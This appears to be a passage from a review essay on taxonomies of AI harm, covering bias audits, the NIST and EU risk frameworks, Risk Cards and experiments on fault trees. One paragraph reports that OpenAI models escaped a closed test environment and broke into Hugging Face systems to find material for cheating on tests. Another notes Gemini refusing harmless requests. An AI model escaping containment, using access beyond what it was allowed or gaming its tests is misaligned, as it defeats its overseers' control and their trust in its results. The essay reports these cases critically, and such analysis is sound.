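Corvi and colleagues also hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched as soon as a system produces the output. This makes the harm easy to count, but it makes entrenchment true by definition, when one might want to test whether it happens. In the terms used earlier, a stereotyping sentence that nobody reads is a hazard. Finding out whether readers come to think worse of the group requires a study of readers. Corvi and colleagues themselves recommend studies of human behaviour over time for one related effect, reduced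 participation in public life.

Erasure is especially hard to measure because the evidence is something missing. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, list six things that a tester has to specify:

1. who or what the system may have erased;
2. the output to examine;
3. the unjust pattern that the output might reproduce;
4. the information that the output ought to reflect;
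5. a better alternative output;
6. how the actual output gives the target less emphasis than the alternative does.

The fourth item rules out some false alarms. For example, a summary doesn't erase people's nationalities if the original document never mentioned them.

### Do annotators agree?

Subtypes are of little use for measurement if people cannot apply them consistently. Fleisig and colleagues had three people rate each of 5,000 AI outputs for stereotyping and demeaning content on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (very). Ratings from the 206 annotators averaged 0.77 for stereotyping and 0.83 for demeaning content. The researchers published each person's ratings separately because they considered disagreement informative, but they did not report an overall coefficient of agreement.

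Corvi and colleagues looked at some of the disputed examples. "Keep your daughters locked up!" had low agreement, possibly because Fleisig's definitions suit descriptions better than commands. In the speech-act scheme, it matches a pattern for urging that a group be treated like children, animals or objects. Annotators also disagreed on whether a joke containing an anti-gay slur was "somewhat" or "very" harmful, a distinction the newer scheme does not include. Corvi and colleagues expect these changes to increase agreement. That seems plausible, but they base it on a reading of examples, not a new round of annotation.

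Greater agreement among raters would not show that their ratings are right. In *StereoTales* (2026), 247 British annotators and a set of language models rated how harmful stereotypes were. The models' average ratings were broadly similar to the annotators', and the models disagreed with one another less than the annotators did. However, the models used the most severe rating only about a third as often as the annotators did, and models from American, European and Chinese companies differed from the annotators on largely the same attributes.

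Even with these problems, separating the subtypes can reveal a lot. Fleisig and colleagues compared three hate-speech detectors whose overall scores were nearly the same (0.58, 0.60 and 0.59 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1). On outputs that contained only stereotyping, one detector was right 64% of the time and the others 25% and 22%. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would have had no reason to prefer that detector.

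### Dialect prejudice

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested the direction of racial bias in language models, including GPT-4. They gave the models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the speakers without mentioning race. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death.

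Earlier writers had expected bias in this direction, but it was surprising how much finding it depended on the way the models were tested. When the researchers asked the models openly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable, so a tester who asked only that question could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. But training on human feedback, which companies use to make models more helpful and less offensive, had not removed the prejudice about dialect.

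According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, models may also give demeaning or condescending replies to prompts in non-standard dialects.

### Hiring audits

Economists have long tested employers by sending out pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. The researchers set each model to give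 its most probable answer every time.

Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs where only the White name got a yes − pairs where only the Black name did) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from May 2023, the difference is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. A large field experiment with human recruiters at 108 big American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. So far, these results seem to support the expectation in the papers that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed.

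Of the other 13 models, all newer, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, one by 5.80 points.

A model with no average gap could still be treating many individual applicants arbitrarily, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. The size of the gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some of these differences may be unrelated to race, since swapping two White names might also change some answers.

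Gao and colleagues suggest that the training after a model's initial learning from text first pushed models past equality and later brought them closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this account, with a gap of 2.12 points in favor of White names in 2023, 0.61 in favor of Black names in 2024 and none in 2026. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not observe or vary the training. They also had only one model from 2023, where the trend starts. Two Meta models released four months apart in 2024 had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, but they also differed in size.

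The direction of a model's bias may depend on the task as much as on the date. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which concerns hiring in Japan, describes an earlier test of ten models on real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. Seven models were biased against men in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 showed significant bias in all three. GPT-3.5's bias also appears to have been against men. If so, it disadvantaged men in this study and women in another. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that its bias has a single direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that the framing of the task and gendered wording in job advertisements may change the result.

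The procedure can vary too. *FAIRE* (2025) had models either score résumés one at a time or rank them in groups of five, and reported noticeable differences in scores between résumés with different racial and gender cues. Gao's test gives only a yes or no on very short profiles, and no human recruiter accepts or overrules the answer. No real applicant lost an interview, so the test measures a hazard rather than an actual harm.

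Real applicants have alleged discrimination in the direction that earlier writers expected. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face a class action alleging discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The audit can't show whether those claims are true, because it did not test Workday's product or vary applicants' age.

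### When a correction goes wrong

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people, after users who asked for historical scenes got pictures of, for example, Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

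An image generator that draws nearly every doctor as a white man reinforces a stereotype, and showing a variety of doctors is a sensible response. The same correction fails when a request refers to particular people or a particular period. In the terms that Liu and colleagues later proposed for erasure, a request for German soldiers in 1943 includes information that the picture should reflect, while a request for "a doctor" specifies much less.

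Some researchers had anticipated this problem. In her 2017 talk, Crawford discussed Google's decision to change its image search after results for "CEO" showed almost only men. She asked who decides what to correct, and whose idea of neutrality they apply. Katzman and colleagues showed how reducing one representational harm can increase another. Removing tags for gender or race avoids treating these categories as fixed, but it can also erase the groups those tags identify. Giving similar tags to images of Black and white football players may reduce stereotyping, but it can also hide how race has affected the players' lives.

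These warnings come close to predicting the kind of failure Gemini had, but they do not identify which corrections would go too far, for which requests, or how often. The subtype names are even less informative. All three schemes list "stereotyping" and "erasing" as separate entries, and only Katzman's paper, in its discussion of countermeasures, explains that a developer may have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

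### Whether a category needs a direction

One could reply that a heading such as "discrimination" only needs to make people check for unequal treatment, and that they can find out for themselves who is losing. On this view, the category worked in the hiring audits. Gao and colleagues looked for a racial gap, found one in most of the models, and called it unfair whichever group it favored.

This defence works well for the heading but less well for the text beneath it. Shelby and colleagues write that allocative harms fall on historically marginalised groups, and give the example of ranking systems that may put men's résumés first. Gao's result for GPT-3.5-turbo fits that example, but most results for newer models contradict it. However, Shelby's team was describing what researchers had written up to July 2022, before any of these models came out. Its statement may also still hold for other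 systems and decisions. Hofmann's results suggest that it could hold even for a model that favours Black names, if dialect rather than a name reveals the applicant's race.

Predicting the wrong direction of bias does little damage if the test can detect a gap either way, as Gao's could. It does more damage if a company checks only whether the model disadvantages the group expected to be harmed, or keeps correcting the model without checking whether it now favours that group. Shelby and colleagues themselves warn that a taxonomy can draw attention away from harms it omits. Repeating the name-swap test after each round of training would show whether the company had closed the gap or reversed it. Testing with dialect as well as names would make it harder to mistake hidden prejudice for prejudice that has been removed.

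## Lists in risk reviews: NIST, the EU Code of Practice and company frameworks

In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published a list of 12 risks from generative AI, with just over 200 suggested actions for managing them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is better known as the Generative AI Profile, or AI 600-1. It adapts NIST's general framework of almost the same name from January 2023, and both are voluntary. The profile shows how a taxonomy can become a procedure, because NIST tagged each action with the risks it addresses.

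| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident false statements that may mislead users |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing needed to train and run models |
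| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance, needless distrust and emotional entanglement |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying and exposure of trade secrets |
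| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic images of child abuse, and sexual images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has vetted properly |

NIST acknowledges that some of these labels refer to an outcome, while others refer to a source of risk or the thing at risk. The entries therefore overlap. If a chatbot invents a court case, that is confabulation, and if the story spreads, it also damages information integrity. Anyone counting incidents by category would have to decide whether to count this as one incident or two.

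NIST's list is supposed to contain only risks that already had some empirical evidence. The weapons entry fits this rule poorly, because in 2024 NIST itself summarized the research as showing that language models gave an attacker little more help than a search engine. NIST does not estimate the likelihood or magnitude of any of the 12 risks, and it considers the scale of confabulation's consequences difficult to estimate. It leaves those estimates to whoever uses the profile.

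### From information integrity to evidence

The actions follow the four functions of the 2023 framework: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (find out how people will use the system and what could go wrong), measure, and manage. A reviewer who cares about one risk can pick out the actions that have its tag. Suppose a company is about to release an image generator and wants to deal with information integrity. Its main steps would be roughly these:

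1. It sets risk tiers, with abuses of information integrity among the criteria, and prepares a plan to halt the release if the risk turns out to be unacceptable.
2. It identifies possible harms, such as deepfakes and tampered photographs, and ranks them by likelihood and potential impact. It also judges how well provenance tools, which record where content came from and who altered it, would deal with each one. A hidden watermark in an image is such a tool.
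3. It tests the tools and measures how often its detector misses generated images and how often it flags genuine ones.
4. It studies how people understand the labels on content and what they do after seeing them.
5. It records the risks it cannot measure, with the reasons.
6. It decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk.

The third step produces the firmest evidence, but even this needs care. Say the detector recognises 95% of the company's own images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. A newspaper checks 100,000 pictures, of which 2,000 came from the generator. The detector flags 1,900 of these and 980 of the 98,000 genuine ones, so about a third of the flagged pictures are real. At a newspaper that receives fewer generated pictures, the share would be higher, with exactly the same detector. (These figures are invented.)

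The error rates also don't show whether anybody was deceived. NIST's example of damage to information integrity is the fake Pentagon picture from 2023. A watermark would have helped only if the picture came from a generator that added one and stock traders had checked for it before selling. The fourth step could show something about how people react to labels, but it takes much more work than testing a detector, and a company in a hurry might well stop at the third.

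The number of actions listed for a risk is a poor guide to its importance. In the govern, map and measure tables, nearly 60 actions are tagged for information integrity, compared with 13 for confabulation and four for environmental impacts. NIST had limited the public working group behind the profile to four subjects: governance, content provenance, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. Many of the information integrity actions concern provenance. Provenance labels suit forged pictures, but a label that identifies a chatbot as the source of a false answer does not correct the answer. The profile includes some actions that address false answers, such as fact-checking and comparing output with known facts.

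NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for releasing a system but doesn't propose any. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, by an auditing company, goes further for one risk, the leaking of personal data, by turning published test results into a grade. The tests were run on GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and tried to extract them. The model disclosed none when simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of a model disclosing an address, and 84% after three examples. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the worst severity determines the grade, an E. The average rate, 45%, would not have shown how sharply disclosure rose after a few examples.

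This improves on a bare category, but "severity" here mostly reflects how often the model failed a test, even though leaking an email address usually matters less than leaking a medical record. Eticas calls the thresholds a first attempt and notes that a single leak may deserve a high severity in regulated settings. It keeps its thresholds for most other risks private, so outsiders can't check whether they are sensible.

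### The order to remove misinformation

On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that instructed NIST to revise the 2023 framework. According to NIST, the revision is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

In February 2026 nine business associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure while making "targeted modifications". ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they praise the framework as a "common language" and mention companies that have invested heavily in using it. The quoted passages don't discuss the three topics.

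In August 2026, more than a year after the order, NIST still described the revised version as in progress. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework. The page's title follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST has meanwhile carried out other parts of the plan, including issuing guidance in October 2026 on incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls.

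The instruction names the 2023 framework but not the Generative AI Profile. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the profile in June 2026. The three topics are most visible as categories in the profile, which has separate entries for bias and environmental impacts and names misinformation in its entry on information integrity and its action on ranking harms. NIST also kept a task group on the bias and limitations of generative tools when it dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

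If NIST did cut "misinformation" from the profile, a company could keep testing watermarks, since that action doesn't depend on the word. But earlier in the process, a reviewer who had not thought of false information would have no prompt to consider it. Neither the entry's inclusion under one administration nor its removal under the next is evidence of how likely or serious the harm is.

### What signatories of the EU Code must assess

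The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its chapter on safety and security concerns only the most capable models, those that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter must assess four risks every time:

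- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

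Everything else goes through a broader identification step. The signatory lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, considers the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic for its model. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. Most of the harms on DeepMind's 2021 list could enter a review only through this step, and the signatory can conclude that a given harm is not systemic. A hiring tool falls under a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technical standards for that part have missed their deadline.

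After identifying the systemic risks, the signatory describes scenarios for each one, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number, a position on a risk matrix or a verbal judgement. The signatory then compares the risk with tiers it has defined in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. For the four mandatory risks, it must define the tiers by the model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. A company can therefore comply with an estimate as loose as "unlikely but severe" and base most of its decision on what the model can do in tests. This may be reasonable for biological weapons, where there are few cases to count. For manipulation, a capability score doesn't measure how many people see the persuasive text or how many of them change their minds.

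The Commission could not fine signatories for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models during the Code's first year, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. That summer, OpenAI, which has signed the Code, disclosed that models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material for cheating on the tests. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, point out that an independent investigation described several human design decisions that had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May.

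The Code already covered both relevant categories, loss of control and cyber offence, a year before the incident. But the failure seems to have been in how people set up an experiment and followed up an early sign of trouble, which no choice of categories would have fixed.

### Anthropic's dimensions and OpenAI's thresholds

In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a post called *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*. Its framework covers five dimensions of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. For each dimension, reviewers consider how likely the harm is, how many people and which groups it would affect, how long it would last, what the AI contributes to it, and whether countermeasures are feasible. The company keeps a separate policy for catastrophic risks.

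One of Anthropic's examples is a model that can operate a computer by itself. Reviewers look at the software it might use. Access to banking sites could make fraud easier, and access to messaging tools could help with phishing or influence campaigns. Starting from what the product can do is more informative than asking in general whether the model poses an "economic" risk.

These factors are very similar to the first section's questions about direction, frequency, magnitude and timing. But they are for the company's staff to answer, and the post gives no ratings or weights. Two reviewers could answer them differently, and an outsider can't compare the answers with what later happened.

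OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is narrower. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The second, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means roughly thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

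There is a decent case for this, because how much harm a persuasive model does depends on who uses it, for what and on whom, and OpenAI can observe some of that only after release. A persuasiveness score from laboratory experiments like those described in the next sections would not establish how much harm the model would do. However, investigators will miss some misuse, and by the time they find the rest, some people will have already read the text. Requiring harm to be sudden or irreversible also tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly. If a model shifted millions of people's opinions a little over several years, the effect might never qualify, however large it was in total.

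Three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework, the EU Code came out with harmful manipulation among its four mandatory risks, so the company still has to assess a similar risk for European regulators. In September 2026, Domino and Weedon still referred readers to the 2025 version of the framework and noted that OpenAI planned to revisit it after the Hugging Face incident. A containment failure prompted that review, not new evidence about persuasion.

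| Harm | NIST profile, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | OpenAI framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named risk | Mandatory | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Named risk | Mandatory | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Not on the list | Mandatory | Self-improvement tracked; some related abilities under study |
| Manipulation of beliefs | Part of information integrity | Mandatory | Removed; rules and monitoring instead |
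| Discrimination | Named risk | Broader identification step | Outside the framework |
| Environmental damage | Named risk | Broader identification step | Outside the framework |
| Emotional dependence | Part of human-AI configuration | Broader identification step, under public mental health | Outside the framework, though OpenAI later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests |

A company may still address a harm that its framework leaves out. OpenAI, for example, has other policies for discrimination. The framework determines whether a test result can stop a release, and at what level.

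### Risk Cards

These lists give limited help to an employee reviewing one chatbot for one purpose. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls taxonomies invaluable for mapping the field but "too broad" for individual assessments. False information, for example, may be a high risk when somebody asks a model about politics but a low one when somebody uses it to write fiction. The paper proposes a short standard document for each specific risk, which people can reuse for different models and products.

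Here is what a card might contain for a pharmacy's chatbot. The entries are invented, while the parts come from the paper.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and description | The chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe together |
| Place in existing taxonomies | DeepMind: material harm from false information. Shelby and colleagues: diminished health and well-being |
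| Who may suffer which harm | Patient: physical injury. Pharmacy: legal liability |
| Evidence | A published case or a realistic scenario |
| Conditions for harm | The patient takes both medicines, believes the answer, and no pharmacist checks it |
| Sample | A question about the two medicines, with a false answer from a real model |

The line on conditions is probably the most useful, because it shows that the pharmacy could prevent the injury without improving the model, by having a pharmacist check answers about combinations of medicines. It also shows when the card doesn't apply. For example, the same false sentence in a novelist's draft would hurt nobody unless a reader took it as advice.

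Derczynski and colleagues ask for each harm to be paired with a victim because the same output can injure different people in different ways. They advise against naming the model that produced the sample, since models change quickly and the sample is meant to inspire further tests. Anyone may add or edit cards, so that a few laboratories do not decide which risks count. The starter set, however, comes from a literature review and has the blind spots of such reviews.

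A completed card records the kind of harm, how it happens and who suffers it, which covers three of the six questions in the first section. It has no line for how often the harm occurs or how many people it affects. This omission is partly deliberate, because the researchers wanted a qualitative complement to automated tests, which they considered brittle. A pharmacy with 40 cards and time to deal with only five would need another way to choose among them.

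### Context, trade-offs and power

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*. They argue that harms arise when a system meets particular people in a particular setting, so a list for all settings will always be incomplete. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT in so many settings that evaluators tend to focus on harms they can detect by testing the model alone. Having separate taxonomies for language models, image generators and speech generators implies that the technology is the main cause of harm and that its developers should deal with it. One could instead write separate taxonomies for schools, courts and hospitals.

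Their second argument is that some impacts have no common scale. If a model works badly in an Indigenous language, its developer can improve it by collecting more text in that language. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities put control over their cultural knowledge, including language data, ahead of wider access to language technology. A taxonomy can list both unequal performance and loss of control over data, but it can't establish how much of one is worth accepting to reduce the other. Berman and colleagues argue that the communities should lead that decision.

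This applies to NIST's request that organisations rank harms by likelihood and impact, and to the formula in the first section, which requires a single unit of severity. A company with a limited budget will rank the harms anyway, if only by choosing what to test first. An explicit ranking at least lets other people dispute it. But the reply doesn't answer who should do the ranking, which is the main issue in the example.

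Berman and colleagues' third argument is that lists carry power, because including a harm makes it a legitimate subject for evaluators and omitting it makes it easier to ignore. Domino and Weedon make a similar point about company taxonomies, which serve internal needs such as setting priorities and satisfying regulators, but can also influence which risks the public worries about. The instruction to NIST is a clear example, since a government changed a list by order. It also slightly complicates the argument, because Berman and colleagues want stakeholders or governments to lead AI oversight, and governments have their own reasons for wanting some harms off the list.

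They conclude that monitoring systems in use, with the people affected taking part, may work better than predicting harm. They go too far in calling predictions about impacts unverifiable. A claim about every use of a model may be impossible to verify, but the hiring audits in the previous section tested a prediction about one decision in one country and found that its direction had changed. Monitoring also comes too late for some harms. A few complaints could reveal that a chatbot gives bad advice on benefits, but a regulator would not want to learn from monitoring that a model had helped someone with a biological weapon.

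The criticism that general lists do not fit particular sectors is easier to act on. In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue that a sector's norms and values can differ from those of society at large, or even conflict with them. They study education and find that some harms are much more intense there. NIST's entry on overreliance may help explain why. Letting a model draft a letter saves an accountant time, but it may defeat the purpose of the exercise for a pupil.

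Several organisations have responded by adding material specific to a sector or user. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a version of its framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST published AI 200-2, a draft four-stage method that helps organisations build their own evaluations. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* allows sector annexes that adjust its tests and thresholds.

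Kennedy and Vargas Campos would probably not be satisfied with an annex that experts write on a sector's behalf. They distinguish "translation", in which somebody carries general principles into a new setting, from "vernacularization", in which the people who work or learn there help rework the principles. Participation takes time, and teachers in different towns may come up with different categories, which makes results harder to compare. Keeping the general list as a fixed reference and noting where each local category belongs in it, as Risk Cards do, would preserve some comparability.

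A list may also be more useful in such a discussion than as a forecast. Berman and colleagues accept that taxonomies can help people identify whom a system might affect, and can inform governance if representative institutions exist to use them. A school board deciding on a chatbot could go through NIST's 12 risks with teachers, parents and pupils, remove those that don't apply and add any that are missing. The entry on human-AI configuration would be useful if it led a parent to ask what happens to children who use the chatbot for company, even though NIST doesn't estimate how many would.

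## Experiments on whether a list helps people foresee harm

A company or school board that goes through a list of harms hopes to think of some it would otherwise have missed. Psychologists were studying how lists affect such judgments long before language models existed. The best-known experiment is about a car that won't start.

### The pruned fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a tree with six main causes of a car's failure to start, plus a branch for "all other problems". The students had to think of 100 trips that such failures delayed by at least a minute, and estimate how many of the delays each branch caused.

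One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the six causes removed. The researchers told everyone that the categories probably did not cover all possibilities. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, shown here as percentages.

| Cause | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
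| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other" if students had allowed for the missing causes | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the full tree gave 39 points to the causes missing from the first pruned tree. Among students who saw that pruned tree, only about 6 of those points, or 16%, reappeared under "all other problems". For the second pruned tree, the figure was 15 of 53 points, or 28%. The rest went to the causes still listed. In a follow-up study, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely.

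Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. Those who saw the pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, when they should have given it 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing points and the students only 16%, though the groups were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

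The experiment compared the groups' estimates with one another, not with repair records, so it doesn't show which group was most accurate. But the two estimates for the same causes, 47% and 14% of the delays, cannot both be right.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show (availability), may be unsure which causes belong under which branch (ambiguity), or may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The study identified availability as the broad cause. Credibility may still matter for harm taxonomies, because readers could reasonably assume that a government agency or a leading laboratory would not omit a major harm.

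### Why naming the parts matters

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a more general account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares two possibilities, A and B:

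judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Suppose a parcel is late, and somebody gives "bad weather" a support of 2 and "some other cause" a support of 8. The judged probability of bad weather is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If the first option is instead worded "snow, flooding, high winds or other bad weather", the list may bring more possibilities to mind and raise its support to 4. The judged probability is then 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, although the two phrases cover the same events. Tversky and Koehler call listing the possibilities in this way "unpacking". Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect, so a list of things that can go wrong at a sorting office would make bad weather seem less likely.

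Their experiments confirmed these main predictions. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies rather than probabilities. The students in the fault-tree study estimated frequencies, which makes that result more striking.

The formula implies that the judged probabilities of A and B always add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% and proposed an extension of the theory.

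### The pull toward equal shares

The number of categories can also change a judgment. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased toward an equal share for every category on offer. They suggest that people start with equal shares, which they call an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect is called partition dependence, and a simple formula describes it:

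judged probability = w(1/n) + (1 − w)p

Here n is the number of categories, p is the probability the person would assign to a category without the bias, and w is the strength of the pull toward equal shares, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (every category gets the same probability).

Take the late parcel again, with p = 20% for bad weather and w = 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

- With two categories, "bad weather" and "anything else", the judged probability is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%.
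- With bad weather and four other causes, it is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 20% = 20%.
- If the list keeps those four causes but splits bad weather into snow, flooding and wind, weather has three of the seven categories. Its parts add up to 0.3 × 3/7 + 0.7 × 20%, or about 27%.

The person has learned nothing about parcels or the weather between one version and the next.

The pull toward equal shares cannot by itself explain the students' answers to the fault tree. In the full tree, the three causes that the researchers later removed and "all other problems" made up four of seven categories. In the first pruned tree, "all other problems" covered all of these causes and was one of four categories. If the students had given every category an equal share, the share given to these causes would have fallen by 32 points, from 57% to 25%. It actually fell by 33 points, from 46.8% to 14.0%. For the pull alone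 to produce that drop, its weight w would have to be slightly more than 1, which is impossible, and the students' answers for the full tree were far from equal. They must also have failed to think of some of the missing causes.

The formula suggests a partial remedy, which Clemen and Ulu (2008) explore in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. Suppose our judge's unbiased belief in "bad weather or a van breakdown", as against everything else, is 30%. The formula gives 36%. Subtracting the 29% for bad weather alone cancels the pull toward equal shares and leaves 7% for a breakdown, which is the unbiased 10% multiplied by 0.7. Doing the same for every cause and rescaling the results to add up to 100% would recover the original beliefs. Real answers would fit the formula less exactly, and the method can't supply a cause that nobody has thought of.

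Fox and Clemen's result concerns categories that don't overlap and together cover everything. Applying it to harm taxonomies takes some care, because a chatbot can leak data and mislead people in the same week. The formula applies better to questions such as what share of next year's incidents will fall under each heading. An equal share would be 17% on DeepMind's 2021 list and 8% on NIST's.

### Do people name more harms?

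*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI means "responsible AI", describes an abundance of templates and checklists for developers. There is less evidence that these aids work. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams completed one of three prominent assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot that was either general-purpose or designed to interview job candidates. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms.

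Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a taxonomy more directly with Farsight, a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It displays news articles about related AI incidents, and a language model suggests possible uses, people who might be affected, and harms. In earlier interviews, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing instructions, which gave the researchers reason to think that developers needed prompting.

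The experiment had 42 participants, recruited through Google. They first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser, without help. Next, they considered software for detecting toxic text, with one of three aids: Farsight, a version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined a Microsoft procedure with Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

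On average, the 14 people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and the 14 who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. Practice alone can't explain the increases, because the guide group had the same practice.

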